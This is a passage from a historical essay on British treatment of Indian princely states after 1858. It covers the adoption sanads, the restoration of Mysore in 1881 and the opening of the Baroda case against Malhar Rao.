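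Her complaint about the treaties was strong, since even the directors had admitted that Awadh's kings kept theirs. By November 1858 the British no longer recognised any treaty with Awadh, so the Queen's promise to maintain treaties did not help its royal family. Some British writers had said much the same about the annexation. One polemic, available on the Internet Archive, accused the Company of forcing its rule on Awadh "because we coveted their rupees".

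The Begum could also have pointed out that Canning's confiscation of almost all the land in Awadh still stood in law, despite the Queen's promise to protect inherited estates. The Queen ended her proclamation by calling her subjects' contentment "Our Security", but Ellenborough had warned in his April despatch, reprinted on Papers Past, that there could be no contentment "where there is general confiscation".

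The Begum was less convincing on the amnesty. She had good reason to discredit it, since she lost a soldier each time one of her men accepted it. Canning wrote to the Queen in July 1859 that rebel leaders, including the Begum "or rather the Begum's infamous advisers", had persuaded their followers that the government meant to trap and kill them. He had his own reasons to blame the leaders, and he admitted that some thousands of men were still holding out. But *The Leader* had reported rebels dispersing under the Queen's terms, and *The Trial of the King of Dehli* says that many surrendered. None of these accounts, all of them British, contains any sign of a trap.

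The refusal to return Awadh did not prove that the British would annex more states. Returning it would have meant giving up a large province and restoring a dynasty whose supporters had just fought them. They gave up much less by leaving Gwalior and Patiala alone, and the rulers of both had helped them in the rebellion. The British could therefore keep their word to reigning princes out of self-interest while refusing to undo Dalhousie's annexations. They largely did so, and by Taylor's count Upper Burma was the only new territory they added to British India during the rest of Victoria's reign. But the Begum was right that the Queen's words alone were not enough to rely on, because the princes were safe only as long as the British had an interest in keeping them.

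### Quoting the Queen

Several princes, including the rulers of Patiala, Jind, Udaipur and Mysore, sent the Queen their congratulations. Lewin Bowring, Canning's private secretary, who had overseen the translations, later wrote that the proclamation had "tranquilised" the princes' minds.

Loyal addresses also arrived from the cities, and some politely reminded the Queen of her promises. In January 1859 the London Gazette printed one from Poona whose signatories expressed the "fullest confidence in the strict maintenance" of her principles. In the same issue, two members of the Carnatic family, whose title the British had abolished a few years earlier, called the proclamation "the great charter of India's liberty". It had restored nothing to them, so they were probably praising it in the hope of better treatment.

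J. M. Ludlow, an English Christian socialist, expected India's governors to break the Queen's promises, but predicted that "every promise will survive its own violation – and avenge it".

Princes with grievances soon cited the proclamation. The Maharaja of Mysore used it in his campaign to recover his state, and his agents in London said it was worth more than the 70,000 British bayonets in India. In 1876 Salar Jung, the chief minister of Hyderabad, travelled to England hoping to recover Berar from the British. His agent had assured him that the proclamation would allow Hyderabad to renegotiate its old debts to the Company. He met the Queen at Windsor, but officials had made sure he could discuss only "the heat of the weather". She complained to Disraeli that any of her subjects had the right to state his own case.

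The princes appealed to the Queen partly because they had no court to go to, but the government gradually restricted these appeals. From 1867 all letters to her from India had to pass through the Government of India, and from 1878 officials decided which ones she saw.

In British India, the clause on public office caused the longest argument. Candidates for the Indian Civil Service, the senior administration, had to take the entrance examination in England, and many Hindus believed that they would lose caste by crossing the sea. In 1868 Dadabhai Naoroji, a Bombay merchant who later sat in the British Parliament, petitioned for easier entry. Henry Fawcett, a radical MP, took up the petition and told the Commons that Indians regarded the proclamation as "the charter of their liberties". He supported holding the examination in India as well, but without success. By 1884 only eleven Indians had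 passed. In 1893 Naoroji accused the British administration of using "every subterfuge" to defeat the spirit of the Queen's words, though officials could answer that she had opened her service to Indians only "so far as may be".

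## The adoption sanads and guaranteed succession

Despite the Queen's promise of respect, a childless Hindu prince in 1859 still could not be sure the British would let an adopted son succeed him. Almost every ruling house would eventually face this problem. The Spectator pointed out in February 1861 that princes could easily avoid rebellion, but their families were bound to die out without adoption.

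Iyer found that eight rulers among 73 states died without natural heirs from 1848 to 1856. As a rough estimate, if that rate had continued, nearly half the states would have had at least one such death within fifty years. Even a prince with healthy sons had reason to care about the rule, because his grandsons might have none.

### Canning's proposal and London's answer

Canning began with individual princes. While touring northern India, he promised Sindhia of Gwalior, the rulers of Kashmir and Rewa, and some others that the British would recognise their adopted heirs. Bell, in *The Empire in India*, quotes *The Times* praising this recognition as "qualified and exceptional", but it did little to reassure the princes who had not received it.

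On 30 April 1860 Canning asked London to let him extend the promise to the rest. According to The Spectator's summary, he reviewed the history of British dealings with the states and showed that their relation to the paramount power was still uncertain. He credited the princes with acting as breakwaters in 1857, yet they did not know on what terms they held their thrones. He proposed that Hindu rulers be free to adopt, and that Muslim rulers be able to choose an heir from among their sons or, if they had none, from collateral relatives such as brothers, nephews and cousins.

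Canning acted on part of this without waiting for a reply. Five days later, on 5 May 1860, he gave the rulers of Patiala, Jind and Nabha the right to adopt, in sanads that Aitchison prints.

Sir Charles Wood, the Secretary of State, agreed to Canning's proposal in July. The Spectator dates his reply to the 20th and Bell to the 26th. The 26th is more likely, since Bell quotes from the correspondence and a printer could easily mistake a six for a nought. However, Bell's dates are not entirely reliable, because he places the proposal in despatches of 26 April and 10 May. In 1867 a speaker in a Commons debate published by UK Parliament treated Canning's "famous despatch" as the supplement to the Queen's proclamation.

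Wood's one reservation was that he insisted on primogeniture, so a Muslim ruler could not pass over his eldest son for a younger one. The Spectator thought this "poisons the draught" for Muslim princes, arguing that an eldest son sure of the throne could defy his father, and that a party would form around him to wait for his father's death, or hasten it. Much of this rested on a lurid picture of "Asiatic" courts. The same objection also applies to free choice, because a father who can change his mind gives every son a reason to gather supporters, whereas under Wood's rule everyone at least knew in advance who would succeed.

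### What the sanads promised

The Punjab sanads are dated 5 March 1862, in Canning's last weeks in office. Each begins with the Queen's wish to perpetuate the governments of the princes and chiefs "who now govern their own territories". In the standard Hindu form, which Aitchison prints from the copy given to the chief of Kalsia, the British then promise that, on failure of natural heirs, they will "recognize and confirm any adoption of a successor" that accords with Hindu law and the customs of the chief's race. The promise covered adoptions by the chief or any future chief of the state, so the British could not later dismiss it as personal to one ruler, as they had the Carnatic treaty.

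The Muslim form of the sanad, given to the Nawab of Maler Kotla among others, promised recognition of any succession "which may be legitimate according to Mahomedan law". It also applied only if the ruler had no natural heirs, and it left out the choice among sons that Canning had proposed.

The wording of the sanad for Muslim rulers was unclear. In *The Native States of India*, Lee-Warner asked whether "natural heirs" included collateral relatives. If it did, the guarantee would take effect only when a family had almost died out. He thought that a Muslim ruler without sons or grandsons could not prefer an outsider to a relative with a right to inherit, or a distant cousin to a closer one. On that reading, Muslim rulers gained protection against annexation but hardly any choice of successor.

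Patiala's sanad of March 1862 was more generous than the standard form, which made no provision for a ruler who failed to adopt. It repeated the terms of 1860, under which the Maharaja could adopt any descendant of the Phulkian family, to which the rulers of Patiala, Jind and Nabha belonged. If a Maharaja died with neither a son nor an adopted heir, the other two rulers and a British officer would choose a successor from the family. Patiala would survive as a state but pay the British a fine of one-third of its gross annual revenue.

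Canning ended all these sanads with the same condition. The guarantee would stand "so long as your House is loyal to the Crown" and faithful to the treaties, grants and engagements that recorded its obligations.

### Who received one

Well over a hundred rulers across India received sanads. Aitchison's volume on the Punjab and its neighbours lists 33 dated 5 March 1862, for rulers ranging from the Maharaja of Kashmir to hill chiefs with tiny territories. Some rulers received theirs later, such as the Muslim ruler of Khairpur in Sind in 1866.

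For any ruler who held an adoption sanad, it no longer mattered whether his state was "dependent". The hill chiefs show this most clearly. The British had taken their country from Nepal in the war of 1814-16 and restored most of it to them by sanad. Under the test the directors applied to Satara and Karauli, these states were British gifts and could therefore lapse. Baghat had lapsed under Dalhousie, but the British returned it to its ruling family in January 1862, and it received the standard adoption sanad with the rest.

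The assurance on adoption now depended on a chief's rank. Bell quotes the rule that it went to "every chief above the rank of Jaghiredar", meaning the holder of a grant of land revenue. The British refused a sanad to the junior branch of the Kurundwad family, in the Maratha country, because they did not recognise its head as a ruling chief. The Nawab of Mamdot in the Punjab did not qualify either. His sanad of 1864 did not mention adoption. It gave him an estate and a title that would pass to his male issue by primogeniture, but barred him from acting as a magistrate or managing the land.

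Aitchison lists adoption sanads for two Punjab noblemen, Shamsher Singh Sindhanwalia and Raja Tej Singh, as well as for ruling princes. But the words "who now govern" excluded every family that had already lost its territory, including those of Satara, Nagpur and Jhansi. They also excluded the Raja of Mysore, whose state the British were administering.

### A right to adopt, or a promise to recognise adoption

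In the sanads of May 1860, the British government "confers" on the ruler "the right of adopting a successor". In the standard form of 1862, it promises only to recognise an adoption once the ruler has made it. The difference matters because a prince would hold a right whatever the British thought of him, while the promise depended on conditions that they would judge.

Bell denied that the British had conferred anything. He argued that every Hindu already had the right to adopt, and that a man with no hope of a son had a religious duty to do so. He claimed that neither the Mughal emperors nor the Peshwas had ever forbidden adoption in a hereditary ruling family, though they took a fee when the heir succeeded. In his view, Canning and Wood were handing back what Dalhousie had wrongly taken, while writing as if they were being generous. He worried that if the government had given up its claim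 only as a favour, "some future Dalhousie" could revive it.

Lee-Warner, by contrast, called the sanads a concession that no ruler could have claimed, and thought that by accepting one a prince admitted the Crown's right to regulate successions. He pointed out that even the Nizam had sought the Mughal emperor's confirmation when he succeeded in 1803. He also cited an 1844 letter to the new Maharaja of Indore, whose predecessor had died without a son or an adopted heir. In it, the Governor-General told the Maharaja that the throne had been vacant and that the British were granting it to him and his male descendants.

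Bell has the stronger historical argument, though neither writer quite proves his case. The Peshwa charged the small state of Mandvi 100,000 rupees for a succession in 1771 and 150,000 for another in 1776, so Indian overlords clearly expected rulers to seek their approval and pay for it. But charging an heir for his throne is different from refusing him and keeping the territory. The Indore letter shows that the British claimed the right to dispose of a vacant throne before Dalhousie arrived, but they were writing to a man who owed them his position.

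Lee-Warner was the better guide to how the government would behave. In 1884 it ruled that no succession to a state was valid until the British had sanctioned it in some form. At Nawanagar, in western India, the Viceroy recognised the ruler's adopted son, Ranjit Singh, in 1879, then withdrew the recognition when the ruler had a son of his own in 1882. The son later died without an heir, and the British recognised Ranjit Singh again. This was consistent with the sanads, which protected adopted heirs only when there was no natural heir, but it also shows that recognition could be provisional.

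### The same death in 1853 and 1863

The Raja of Jhansi died in 1853, before the change in policy, leaving a five-year-old adopted son. Dalhousie classed the state as dependent, refused to let the boy succeed and annexed it.

If Jhansi had survived and its Raja had died in the same way in 1863, holding the standard Hindu sanad, the British could no longer have argued from the state's origins. They would have asked whether the family had been loyal and kept its engagements, and whether the adoption followed Hindu law and family custom. They would also have wanted proof of the adoption. When the chief of Shahpura died in 1869, his supposed adoption of an heir turned out to have taken place in secret, with no adequate evidence that he had taken part, and the British chose the successor themselves.

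If the Jhansi adoption passed these tests, the British were bound to recognise the boy. The state would survive under him and, by the practice Lee-Warner describes, pay no succession duty.

But the new ruler would be five years old, and somebody would have to govern for him. Bell reports that at Udaipur in August 1863, after scandals among the regents for the underage Maharana, the Viceroy gave the British political agent the highest powers over justice, police and finance until the Maharana was old enough to rule. The British had promised in the treaty of 1818 not to introduce their jurisdiction there. Because adoption tended to produce young rulers, it could save a state from annexation and still lead to a long period of British management.

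The sanads would have given less protection to a state whose ruler died without adopting an heir, as Raghuji Bhonsla of Nagpur did in 1853. The standard sanad protected an adoption by the chief, and Lee-Warner held that a widow could adopt an heir to her husband's private estate but not to his throne. The British would have had to choose a ruler or take the state. In 1891 the ruler of the small state of Ali Rajpur died without adopting an heir. The government declared that it could treat the state as an escheat, or property that reverts to the overlord when there is no heir, but it installed a cousin, Partab Singh. It stressed that he owed the throne to its choice and not to his relationship with the dead ruler.

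The British had thus stopped annexing states that lacked an heir, but they still claimed the right to do so. That partly bears out Bell's fear of a future Dalhousie. Still, Dalhousie might have annexed a state like Ali Rajpur, and his successors nearly forty years later preferred to find it a ruler.

### What the British kept

In his despatch, Canning reserved Britain's power to confiscate a state as punishment for rebellion and to take temporary charge of one where misgovernment was grievous or dangerous. Making such takeovers temporary was the main break with the policy that had led Britain to annex Awadh. Lee-Warner later argued that the British would not have needed at least some of their annexations if they had been willing before 1856 to depose a bad ruler or take over his state for a time.

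The loyalty condition gave the British further discretion. It applied to the "House", so one rebellious ruler could forfeit the guarantee for all his descendants. The condition also required faithfulness to treaties and grants, which was broader still. In the 1860 sanad, the Maharaja of Patiala promised to administer justice, promote his people's welfare and prohibit suttee (the burning of widows), slavery and the killing of infant girls. A strict official could have argued that neglecting these duties broke the terms on which his successors' adoptions depended. The sanads did not say who would judge such a dispute, so the decision was left to the British.

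The right to name an heir also did not allow a ruler to divide his state. The chief of Ali Rajpur, who died in 1862, left a will dividing his state between his two sons. The British set the will aside and recognised the elder as his successor. This kept the state whole, but it also meant a prince could not dispose of his territory as he could of private property.

### "Not of lands but powers"

The Spectator saw the guarantee as a way of strengthening British rule. It argued that only a "common dread of extinction" had united the princes, and that Canning had removed it. A prince with a grievance could no longer expect the others to share it, so he would have to challenge an empire "with the resources of a province". The loyalty condition strengthens this argument, because any prince who joined a rebel would be risking his own family's guarantee. But Canning had given rulers all over India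 the same promise in nearly the same words. If the British broke it in one state, every other ruler who held it would have reason to doubt his own guarantee, and the princes would again have a shared reason to unite.

The paper also offered some comfort to readers who regretted the end of Dalhousie's "mighty scheme". It predicted a new annexation, "not of lands but powers". The princes had already lost the right to make war and peace, and were fast losing control over commercial legislation. Next they would have to give up the power to execute people without trial. Residents would enforce legal codes, English settlers would watch for oppression, and the princes would "subside painlessly into Peers".

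Canning had just done the reverse with the death penalty at Patiala. Since 1847 the Maharaja had needed to refer capital sentences to a British commissioner. In the sanad of May 1860 Canning removed that check and gave him "absolute power of life and death over his own subjects". He also promised that the British would not accept complaints from those subjects or interfere in the Maharaja's household affairs. The hill chiefs, however, still needed British confirmation for death sentences. At least in criminal justice, the British were not consistently taking powers away from Indian rulers.

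The prediction was more accurate for railways, telegraphs and canals. Under the same sanad, the Maharaja had to provide land for railways and imperial roads free. In 1872 Patiala paid for a telegraph line and agreed to apply British telegraph law to it, to employ signallers from the British service and to let British courts try Europeans who broke that law. The following year it joined Jind and Nabha in an agreement for the Sirhind Canal. British officers would build the works and manage the main channels, and could take over the states' part of the system if they judged that a state had neglected its duties. Patiala's gains, according to Aitchison's texts, included the line's revenue and a share of the water. The Maharaja consented to each of these agreements, and none affected his family's right to the throne.

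## Restoring a state: Mysore, 1831 to 1881

The adoption sanads covered only princes who "now govern", and the Raja of Mysore did not govern. British officers had run his state since 1831, he had no son, and successive Governors-General believed that his rights would end with his life. Mysore was about the size of Scotland, with 4 million people and a revenue of about £1 million a year. The British could annex it simply by continuing to run it. Mysore tested their new policy more severely than any other state, because preserving it meant giving up a government they already controlled.

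### The takeover of 1831

Krishnaraja Wodeyar was a child when Wellesley put him on the throne in 1799. The treaty that promised him protection also allowed the British to take over his administration if he misgoverned or if his subsidy payments seemed at risk. In 1831, after a revolt, Lord William Bentinck, the Governor-General, used this power. According to The National Archives, two commissioners took charge at first, and a single commissioner, Mark Cubbon, replaced them in 1834. In 1843 the British abolished the post of Resident because the commissioner could do the work.

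The Government of India later blamed the revolt on twenty years of extravagance, venality and oppression. Sir Henry Rawlinson, an MP, raised the case in the Commons in February 1867. He accepted that the Raja had been weak and dissipated, and did not ask for his return to power. But according to Hansard, he told the House that the subsidy had never fallen into arrears. He argued that the treaty let the British take territory to make up a shortfall, but that they had taken the whole country and kept it.

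In *Remarks on the Mysore Blue-Book*, an 1866 pamphlet supporting the Raja, Bell reports that Bentinck came to regret the takeover and proposed restoring the Raja with more limited powers. Bell was a partisan, but Bentinck's later conduct supports his account. In 1834 Bentinck negotiated a treaty under which the Raja would have ceded some districts and stopped paying the subsidy. London refused to ratify it.

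The Raja kept his title, a stipend of 350,000 rupees a year and a fifth of the state's net revenue. He asked almost every Governor-General to give him back his government. Cubbon ruled largely through Indian officials until he left office in the early 1860s. In 1862 the government reorganised Mysore on the model of the British provinces. The yearly cost of European salaries rose from about £18,000 to about £80,000, so restoration now threatened many more British careers than it would have under Cubbon.

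### One man's throne or a family's?

The legal dispute was over how to interpret two treaties of 1799. In the Partition Treaty, the British and the Nizam of Hyderabad divided the lands they had conquered from Tipu and set part aside for a separate state under the Raja, who was not a party to the treaty. In the Subsidiary Treaty, the British and the Raja settled their relations. If these treaties gave Mysore to the Raja alone, the grant would end at his death, and even a son by birth would have no right to succeed him. If they restored his dynasty, an adopted son would have a strong claim.

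Lord Cranborne (later Lord Salisbury), who became Secretary of State for India in 1866, thought the grant was personal to the Raja. He pointed out that the Partition Treaty gave the British and the Nizam their shares "for ever" but provided only that the Raja should possess his. The treaty for Satara, another state carved out of a conquest, did contain words of perpetuity. Sindhia and Holkar did not need such words because their families were already reigning when the British made terms with them, whereas the Raja had only what the British gave him.

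Lord William Hay, an MP with experience of Indian treaties, found more evidence in Wellesley's papers at the British Museum. Wellesley had removed the words "and his heirs for ever" from the draft of the Partition Treaty as "unnecessary and dangerous". The words "heirs and successors" had also been removed from the draft of the Subsidiary Treaty, although the treaty was still to last "as long as the sun and moon shall endure". In 1801 Wellesley's brother Henry wrote that the British could make any change in the government of Mysore when the Raja died.

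Rawlinson read the same drafts differently. He thought the words were unnecessary because everyone understood that a throne was hereditary, and dangerous because they might have stopped the British from changing how Mysore was administered. Wellesley had written in his despatches of restoring a dynasty, and Rawlinson knew of no precedent in the East for a "life king".

He also challenged those who cited Dalhousie and Canning. Both men had expected the Raja to bequeath Mysore to the British, but a man who holds property only for life cannot leave it to anyone. Canning would not have needed to hope for a bequest if he had been sure that Mysore would come to the British anyway. This weakens Canning's authority on the point, though it is not evidence of what Wellesley had meant.

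The drafts show that Wellesley wanted a free hand when the Raja died. Henry Wellesley's letter also suggests this, but changing the form of a government is different from abolishing the state. The British had also kept the drafts to themselves. Hay argued that the Raja's chief minister had known all about the negotiations, but Hay's only evidence was that the minister had discussed the settlement with Wellesley's commissioners. Sir Edward Colebrooke, another MP, replied that no secret intention of Wellesley's could cancel what the British had done in public. They had put a member of the old royal family on the throne, in front of people who would naturally expect his heirs to succeed him.

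The personal reading also implied that when the Raja died, Mysore would revert to the powers that had granted it, one of which was the Nizam. Hay found a note on a related question, in which Wellesley's adviser proposed that the Company and the Nizam divide a tract the Peshwa had refused, because they alone had the right to offer it. Cranborne dismissed the Nizam's claims as "in the highest degree technical", though his own case against the Raja's heirs was just as technical, and said that no British government would enlarge Hyderabad.

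### The adoption and its refusal

On 18 June 1865 the Raja formally adopted Chamarajendra Wodeyar, a small boy from among his relatives. The Viceroy, Sir John Lawrence, refused to recognise the boy as heir to the state, and Sir Charles Wood, the Secretary of State, upheld the refusal. One MP later called Canning's omission of the Raja from the sanads an "artful dodge".

In London, five members of the Secretary of State's council formally dissented from the treatment of the Raja's claims. They included Sir George Clerk and Sir John Willoughby, who had taken opposite sides over Satara in 1848. According to Bell, Willoughby now denounced the "flagrant injustice" of the Mysore decision.

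The government's accounts suggest that officials in Calcutta had been preparing for Mysore to end as a state, although Wood's defenders later said that he had left its future open and had never ordered annexation. *East India (Mysore Government)*, a House of Commons collection of official correspondence, includes a letter about a fund of 3 million rupees that Lawrence's government had set aside in 1864 to support the Raja's relatives after his death. In 1867 the same government wrote that the reason for the fund had disappeared, because Mysore would no longer lapse and the state could support the relatives itself.

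The Conservatives took office in the summer of 1866, with Cranborne at the India Office. Speaking at Stamford on 12 July, he blamed the rebellion largely on annexation and said that the British now held about as much of India as they could govern. In August the philosopher John Stuart Mill, then an MP, presented a petition asking the Commons to keep Mysore as a separate state. Its signatories included Sir John Low, who had opposed the annexation of Nagpur.

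Cranborne then secretly ordered officials in India to take no steps towards annexation if the Raja died. He did not consult his council, and one member, Sir Erskine Perry, doubted that the order was legal. The Spectator supported Cranborne in October 1866. It considered annexation perfectly legal but thought every prince would see it as an underhand attempt to cancel Canning's guarantee. It argued that the British could press almost any reform on princes who felt sure of their thrones, but that frightened princes would resist passively "at every turn". The paper was willing to sacrifice the people of Mysore to this policy, writing that "Mysore must suffer" if their suffering benefited India as a whole.

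In February 1867 Cranborne announced in the Commons that Britain would not annex Mysore, though he held that the Raja's rights would end at his death and leave the British free to choose. He wanted to respect the wishes of other princes, and he thought a well-governed Indian state gave able Indians a career they could not have under British administration. But he would not promise the boy a throne. A later government would decide, when the boy was about twenty, whether he should rule all of Mysore, part of it or none.

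Cranborne also told the House that the welfare of India's people must override any treaty, but he admitted that a paramount power would be tempted to interpret this principle "rather for its own advantage than its own honour". His decision left Britain open to that temptation for more than a decade.

Cranborne resigned soon afterwards over parliamentary reform. His successor, Sir Stafford Northcote, had little experience of India, but within weeks he settled the question Cranborne had postponed. In a despatch of 16 April 1867, Northcote declined to examine the treaties in detail and ordered that the Raja's family keep the throne through his adopted son. Ten of the fourteen members of Northcote's council opposed the despatch. Rawlinson replied that its supporters included nearly all the members who had served at Indian courts.

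An official who delivered a copy to the Raja reported that he held it for a long time and asked whether it matched the version in the newspapers. The Raja was not entirely satisfied, since he would not recover power himself, but he had saved his state, even though he had no sanad to rely on and most of the government's official advisers opposed him. Without the change of ministry in 1866, the decision might well have gone against him.

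### The Commons debate of 24 May 1867

Hay brought the despatch before the Commons five weeks later, in a debate printed in Hansard. He did not want annexation either, but he complained that Northcote had left the treaty question unanswered and had ordered officials to govern in the boy's name "on the same principles" as before. Hay argued that those principles were now British ones that no Indian ruler could apply, and that if the government meant to restore Mysore, it had to start employing Indians in the state's administration.

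Samuel Laing, who had sat on Canning's council in India, made the main case against restoration. He accepted that Britain had to keep its promises to uphold certain dynasties, but said it had made no such promise to Mysore's, so Northcote was creating a new state without any obligation to do so. Laing added that in a truly independent state, revolt or a palace poisoning ended an unpopular reign. A prince protected by British troops, as Mysore's would be, did not have to fear either, so the British could not "wash our hands of responsibility" for his abuses. In one case he described from Rajputana, people had hung a woman accused of witchcraft from a hook through her back. When a British officer stepped in to stop such cruelty, the local prince complained of interference with his sovereign authority.

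Sir Charles Metcalfe had used similar reasoning at Hyderabad in the 1820s to justify supervising a prince, whereas Laing used it to argue against having one. He pointed to Awadh, where there had once been constant fighting and the great landholders were now importing steam ploughs and forming agricultural societies.

Northcote accepted that the British were responsible for the prince's subjects, but argued that they had "another and a better check than the fear of insurrection", because they could remove a bad ruler from the administration of his state. This would work only if Indians believed that Britain had nothing to gain from removing him. If the British took over Mysore for misrule and then kept it, every prince would see intervention anywhere else as the first step towards annexation. Northcote said that if they later had to intervene in Travancore, a well-run state in the far south,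 people would say that they were doing "by two steps what might as well be done by one".

This was a better argument for restoration than anything in the treaties. On this view, giving Mysore back could help the people of other states by making it easier for the British to act against their rulers. But the argument also left the British to judge when a ruler had failed and how long to stay. They had already stayed in Mysore for thirty-six years, under a treaty that Rawlinson and Colebrooke thought allowed only a temporary occupation.

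Northcote also had a practical objection to Cranborne's plan. Lewin Bowring, who now governed Mysore as commissioner, warned that he could only tell people to "wait and see", and they would assume the British were waiting for a convenient time to annex. The boy would grow up as a pretender instead of a future king. Northcote wanted to use the boy's minority to educate him and to prepare a system of government he could run.

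Cranborne supported his successor and responded to Laing's account of Indian misrule. He said the British government was never guilty of the violence and illegality of Indian rulers, but that its own faults were "more terrible in effect". He listed its attachment to routine, its fear of responsibility, its extreme centralisation and a "listless, heavy heedlessness". He contrasted Awadh with Orissa, a region under British rule where a famine in 1866 had killed about a million people. He thought the simpler Indian form of government would often do better in an emergency unless the British had exceptional men there.

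He also repeated a story from Clerk about Kathiawar, in western India, where British and princely territory lay intermingled. Clerk said that people there often moved from British land to the princes' land, and that he had never heard of anyone moving the other way. The Spectator took this as a reason to doubt that "inelastic" British administration was always a blessing. The story is weak evidence, because Clerk had long favoured the princes and gave no numbers, and people may have moved for lower taxes or cheaper land. The Orissa famine was a much more serious example. It undermined the assumption behind Laing's speech, that subjects of a prince must be worse off than subjects of the Crown, though it did not show that Indian rulers managed famines better.

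### Preparing the transfer

In June 1867, two months after Northcote's despatch, the Government of India asked London to approve higher salaries for British officers in Mysore, even though it was supposed to be preparing for their departure. In November Northcote wrote to Calcutta about increasing the number of Indians in the administration.

The old Raja died in March 1868. *Modern Mysore* (Shama Rao, 1936) describes another dispute over the boy's formal enthronement. Shama Rao was a retired Mysore official with evident affection for the dynasty. The Government of India thought the ceremony premature because it had not yet settled the terms on which the boy would rule. London overruled it, believing that a proclamation alone would not convince people the British were sincere. On 23 September 1868, Bowring and another British officer led the child to the throne by the hand.

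A decade later Lord Lytton's government had to decide what sort of ruler he should be. In a despatch of May 1879, it returned to Laing's problem and attributed it to a new cause. It argued that a badly run state had once risked conquest by its neighbours or annexation by the British, but that British supremacy had removed the first danger and Canning's guarantee the second. As a result, it believed, princes and their ministers were more careless, and the British had to intervene more often. Lytton's government proposed to limit the ruler's powers in writing before he took office, and hoped that Mysore would provide a precedent for other states.

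Lytton's government thus used the guarantee to justify closer control. A prince who could not lose his state did have less reason to govern it well, but the government looked for the remedy mainly in British supervision. When James Gordon, the Chief Commissioner, suggested an assembly of retired officials, leading families and representatives of various interests to discuss laws and budgets, the government called the idea premature. Mysore set up a Representative Assembly soon after the transfer anyway.

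### The terms of 25 March 1881

Chamarajendra took over the government on 25 March 1881, aged eighteen. At the ceremony an official read out a proclamation that British administration had "ceased and determined". The Governor of Madras then handed the new Maharaja a longer document, the Instrument of Transfer, which the Government of India had forbidden anyone to read aloud.

The instrument had 24 articles. Mysore would pay an annual subsidy of 3.5 million rupees, up from 2.45 million. The British based the increase on the cost of 3,000 horsemen whom the state no longer had to maintain for service with their army. They postponed it for five years because the famine of 1876-77 had left Mysore owing the Government of India 8 million rupees.

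The increase was slightly larger than the surplus of about 800,000 rupees that the Government of India had calculated for Mysore in 1865-66. Without annexing Mysore, the British could thus collect much of what annexation would have brought. They still gave up money, because annexation would also have let them cut the ruler's allowance, which they now fixed at 1.3 million rupees a year.

The Governor-General could set the size of the Maharaja's army, and limited it to 1,000 cavalry and 2,000 infantry. The Maharaja could not build or repair fortresses, import arms or employ anyone from outside India without permission. He had to provide land free of charge for British army stations, telegraphs and railways. He gave up jurisdiction over the railway land and the British station at Bangalore, although he remained sovereign there. In return he received the island of Seringapatam, Tipu's old capital,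 which had been British territory since 1799.

Inside the state, the Maharaja had to keep all existing laws in force, and he needed British consent to repeal them or make any material change to the system of administration. He also had to "at all times conform" to the Governor-General's advice on finance, taxes, justice, trade and anything else that affected his subjects' happiness. If he broke any condition, the British could take back the government, and the Governor-General had the final say on whether he had broken one.

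The Maharaja also had an advisory council headed by his chief minister, or Dewan. The British expected him to consult the Resident before appointing future Dewans but did not formally reserve a veto. The Secretary of State, Lord Hartington, told the Commons the day before the transfer that they had accepted the Maharaja's choice of C. V. Rangacharlu as the first Dewan (Hansard). Several European judges and officials stayed for at least eighteen months, after which the government wanted Indians to replace them.

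### A restored ruler and an undisturbed one

The Maharaja of Patiala, who had never lost his state, had much wider powers under his sanad of 1860 than the Maharaja of Mysore and could change laws without permission. The Mysore ruler had far more subjects but governed them under a code he had inherited from British officials.

The Mysore family's right to the throne was also less secure than Patiala's. The throne would go to descendants by birth or adoption, but the instrument let the British pass over an heir for "manifest unfitness". If there were none, the Governor-General could choose any member of another branch of the family.

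Some of this difference went back to Wellesley's treaty, under which Mysore's ruler had never been as free as Patiala's. Other terms, such as the ban on foreign relations, applied to every prince. The 1881 terms were new in their detail. They required an Indian ruler to preserve the administration the British had built, and they made the British the only judge of whether he had done so.

Even so, the British gave back a rich state that they had governed for fifty years. A Conservative minister had promised to return it against the advice of most of his council, and a Liberal government did so fourteen years later. Returning Mysore is better evidence of a lasting change of policy than leaving Gwalior or Patiala alone, which did not require the British to give up anything they held. It is weaker evidence that they had come to trust Indian rulers, since they first had the new Maharaja brought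 up under British guardians and set limits on his powers in a written instrument, which stayed in force until a treaty replaced it in 1913.

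## Removing a ruler but keeping the state: Baroda and Manipur

When Northcote defended the restoration of Mysore in 1867, he relied on Britain's power to remove a bad ruler without taking his state. Deposition, the strongest form of that power, removed the ruler for good and put someone else on the throne, whereas annexation ended the state. Temporary administration was milder. British officers governed while the ruler kept his title, as in Mysore after 1831. The British chose this course at Cambay, in western India, in 1890, after a mob drove out the Nawab in anger at his minister's oppression. According to *The Native States of India*, they sent troops only after telling the Nawab that he must accept their intervention unconditionally. They then required him to give a British officer full powers over his government for a fixed period.

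Once Britain had given up annexation, it needed a penalty such as deposition, because princes protected by its troops would otherwise have had little reason to listen to a Resident. Annexing a state would also have punished the ruler's heirs, ministers and nobles, and alarmed every other prince. Deposition mainly punished the ruler responsible for the misrule, and some of his relatives might even gain from it. Lee-Warner argued that if misrule had justified annexing Awadh, it must also justify something milder. That would not persuade anyone who thought annexing Awadh was wrong, but most of those critics would still have preferred deposition to annexation.

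The British deposed the rulers of Tonk in 1867 and Jhalawar in 1896, and in 1889 they took most of the Maharaja of Kashmir's powers but left him his title. The deposition at Baroda in 1875 mattered more than those at Tonk and Jhalawar because Baroda was one of the great Maratha states and the British put its ruler on trial before deposing him.

### The complaints against Malhar Rao

Malhar Rao became Gaekwar, or ruler, of Baroda in 1870. His brother, the previous Gaekwar, had kept him confined on suspicion of plotting to murder him in 1863. Lord Northbrook, Viceroy from 1872 to 1876, tells the story in *Report by the Viceroy, Lord Northbrook*, a confidential paper of April 1875. He defended his own decisions in it but admitted several mistakes.

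Colonel Robert Phayre became Resident in March 1873 and soon began reporting abuses to the Government of Bombay, which supervised Baroda. A former minister had died in prison, supposedly of poison, and his body had been burned immediately, making an investigation impossible. Another man had died after a flogging in the streets, and the previous ruler's widow said she was in danger. Bombay had its own grievance against Malhar Rao, who was resisting its plans to reorganise the contingent, the cavalry that Baroda had to maintain for British use.

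That winter the government appointed a commission of inquiry under Sir Richard Meade, an officer with long experience of the states. Its other members were two Bombay officials and a former chief minister of Jaipur. The commission confirmed many of Phayre's charges, including torture by junior officials, barbarous methods of collecting revenue, and the abduction of women for forced labour in the palace. The *Baroda Enquiry Commission Report, 1874* (Qatar Digital Library) calls one man's death "very suspicious", but the commissioners could not tell whether he had died of cholera or poison. They declined to act as a court of appeal from the Gaekwar's judges, who had convicted eight people over the death.

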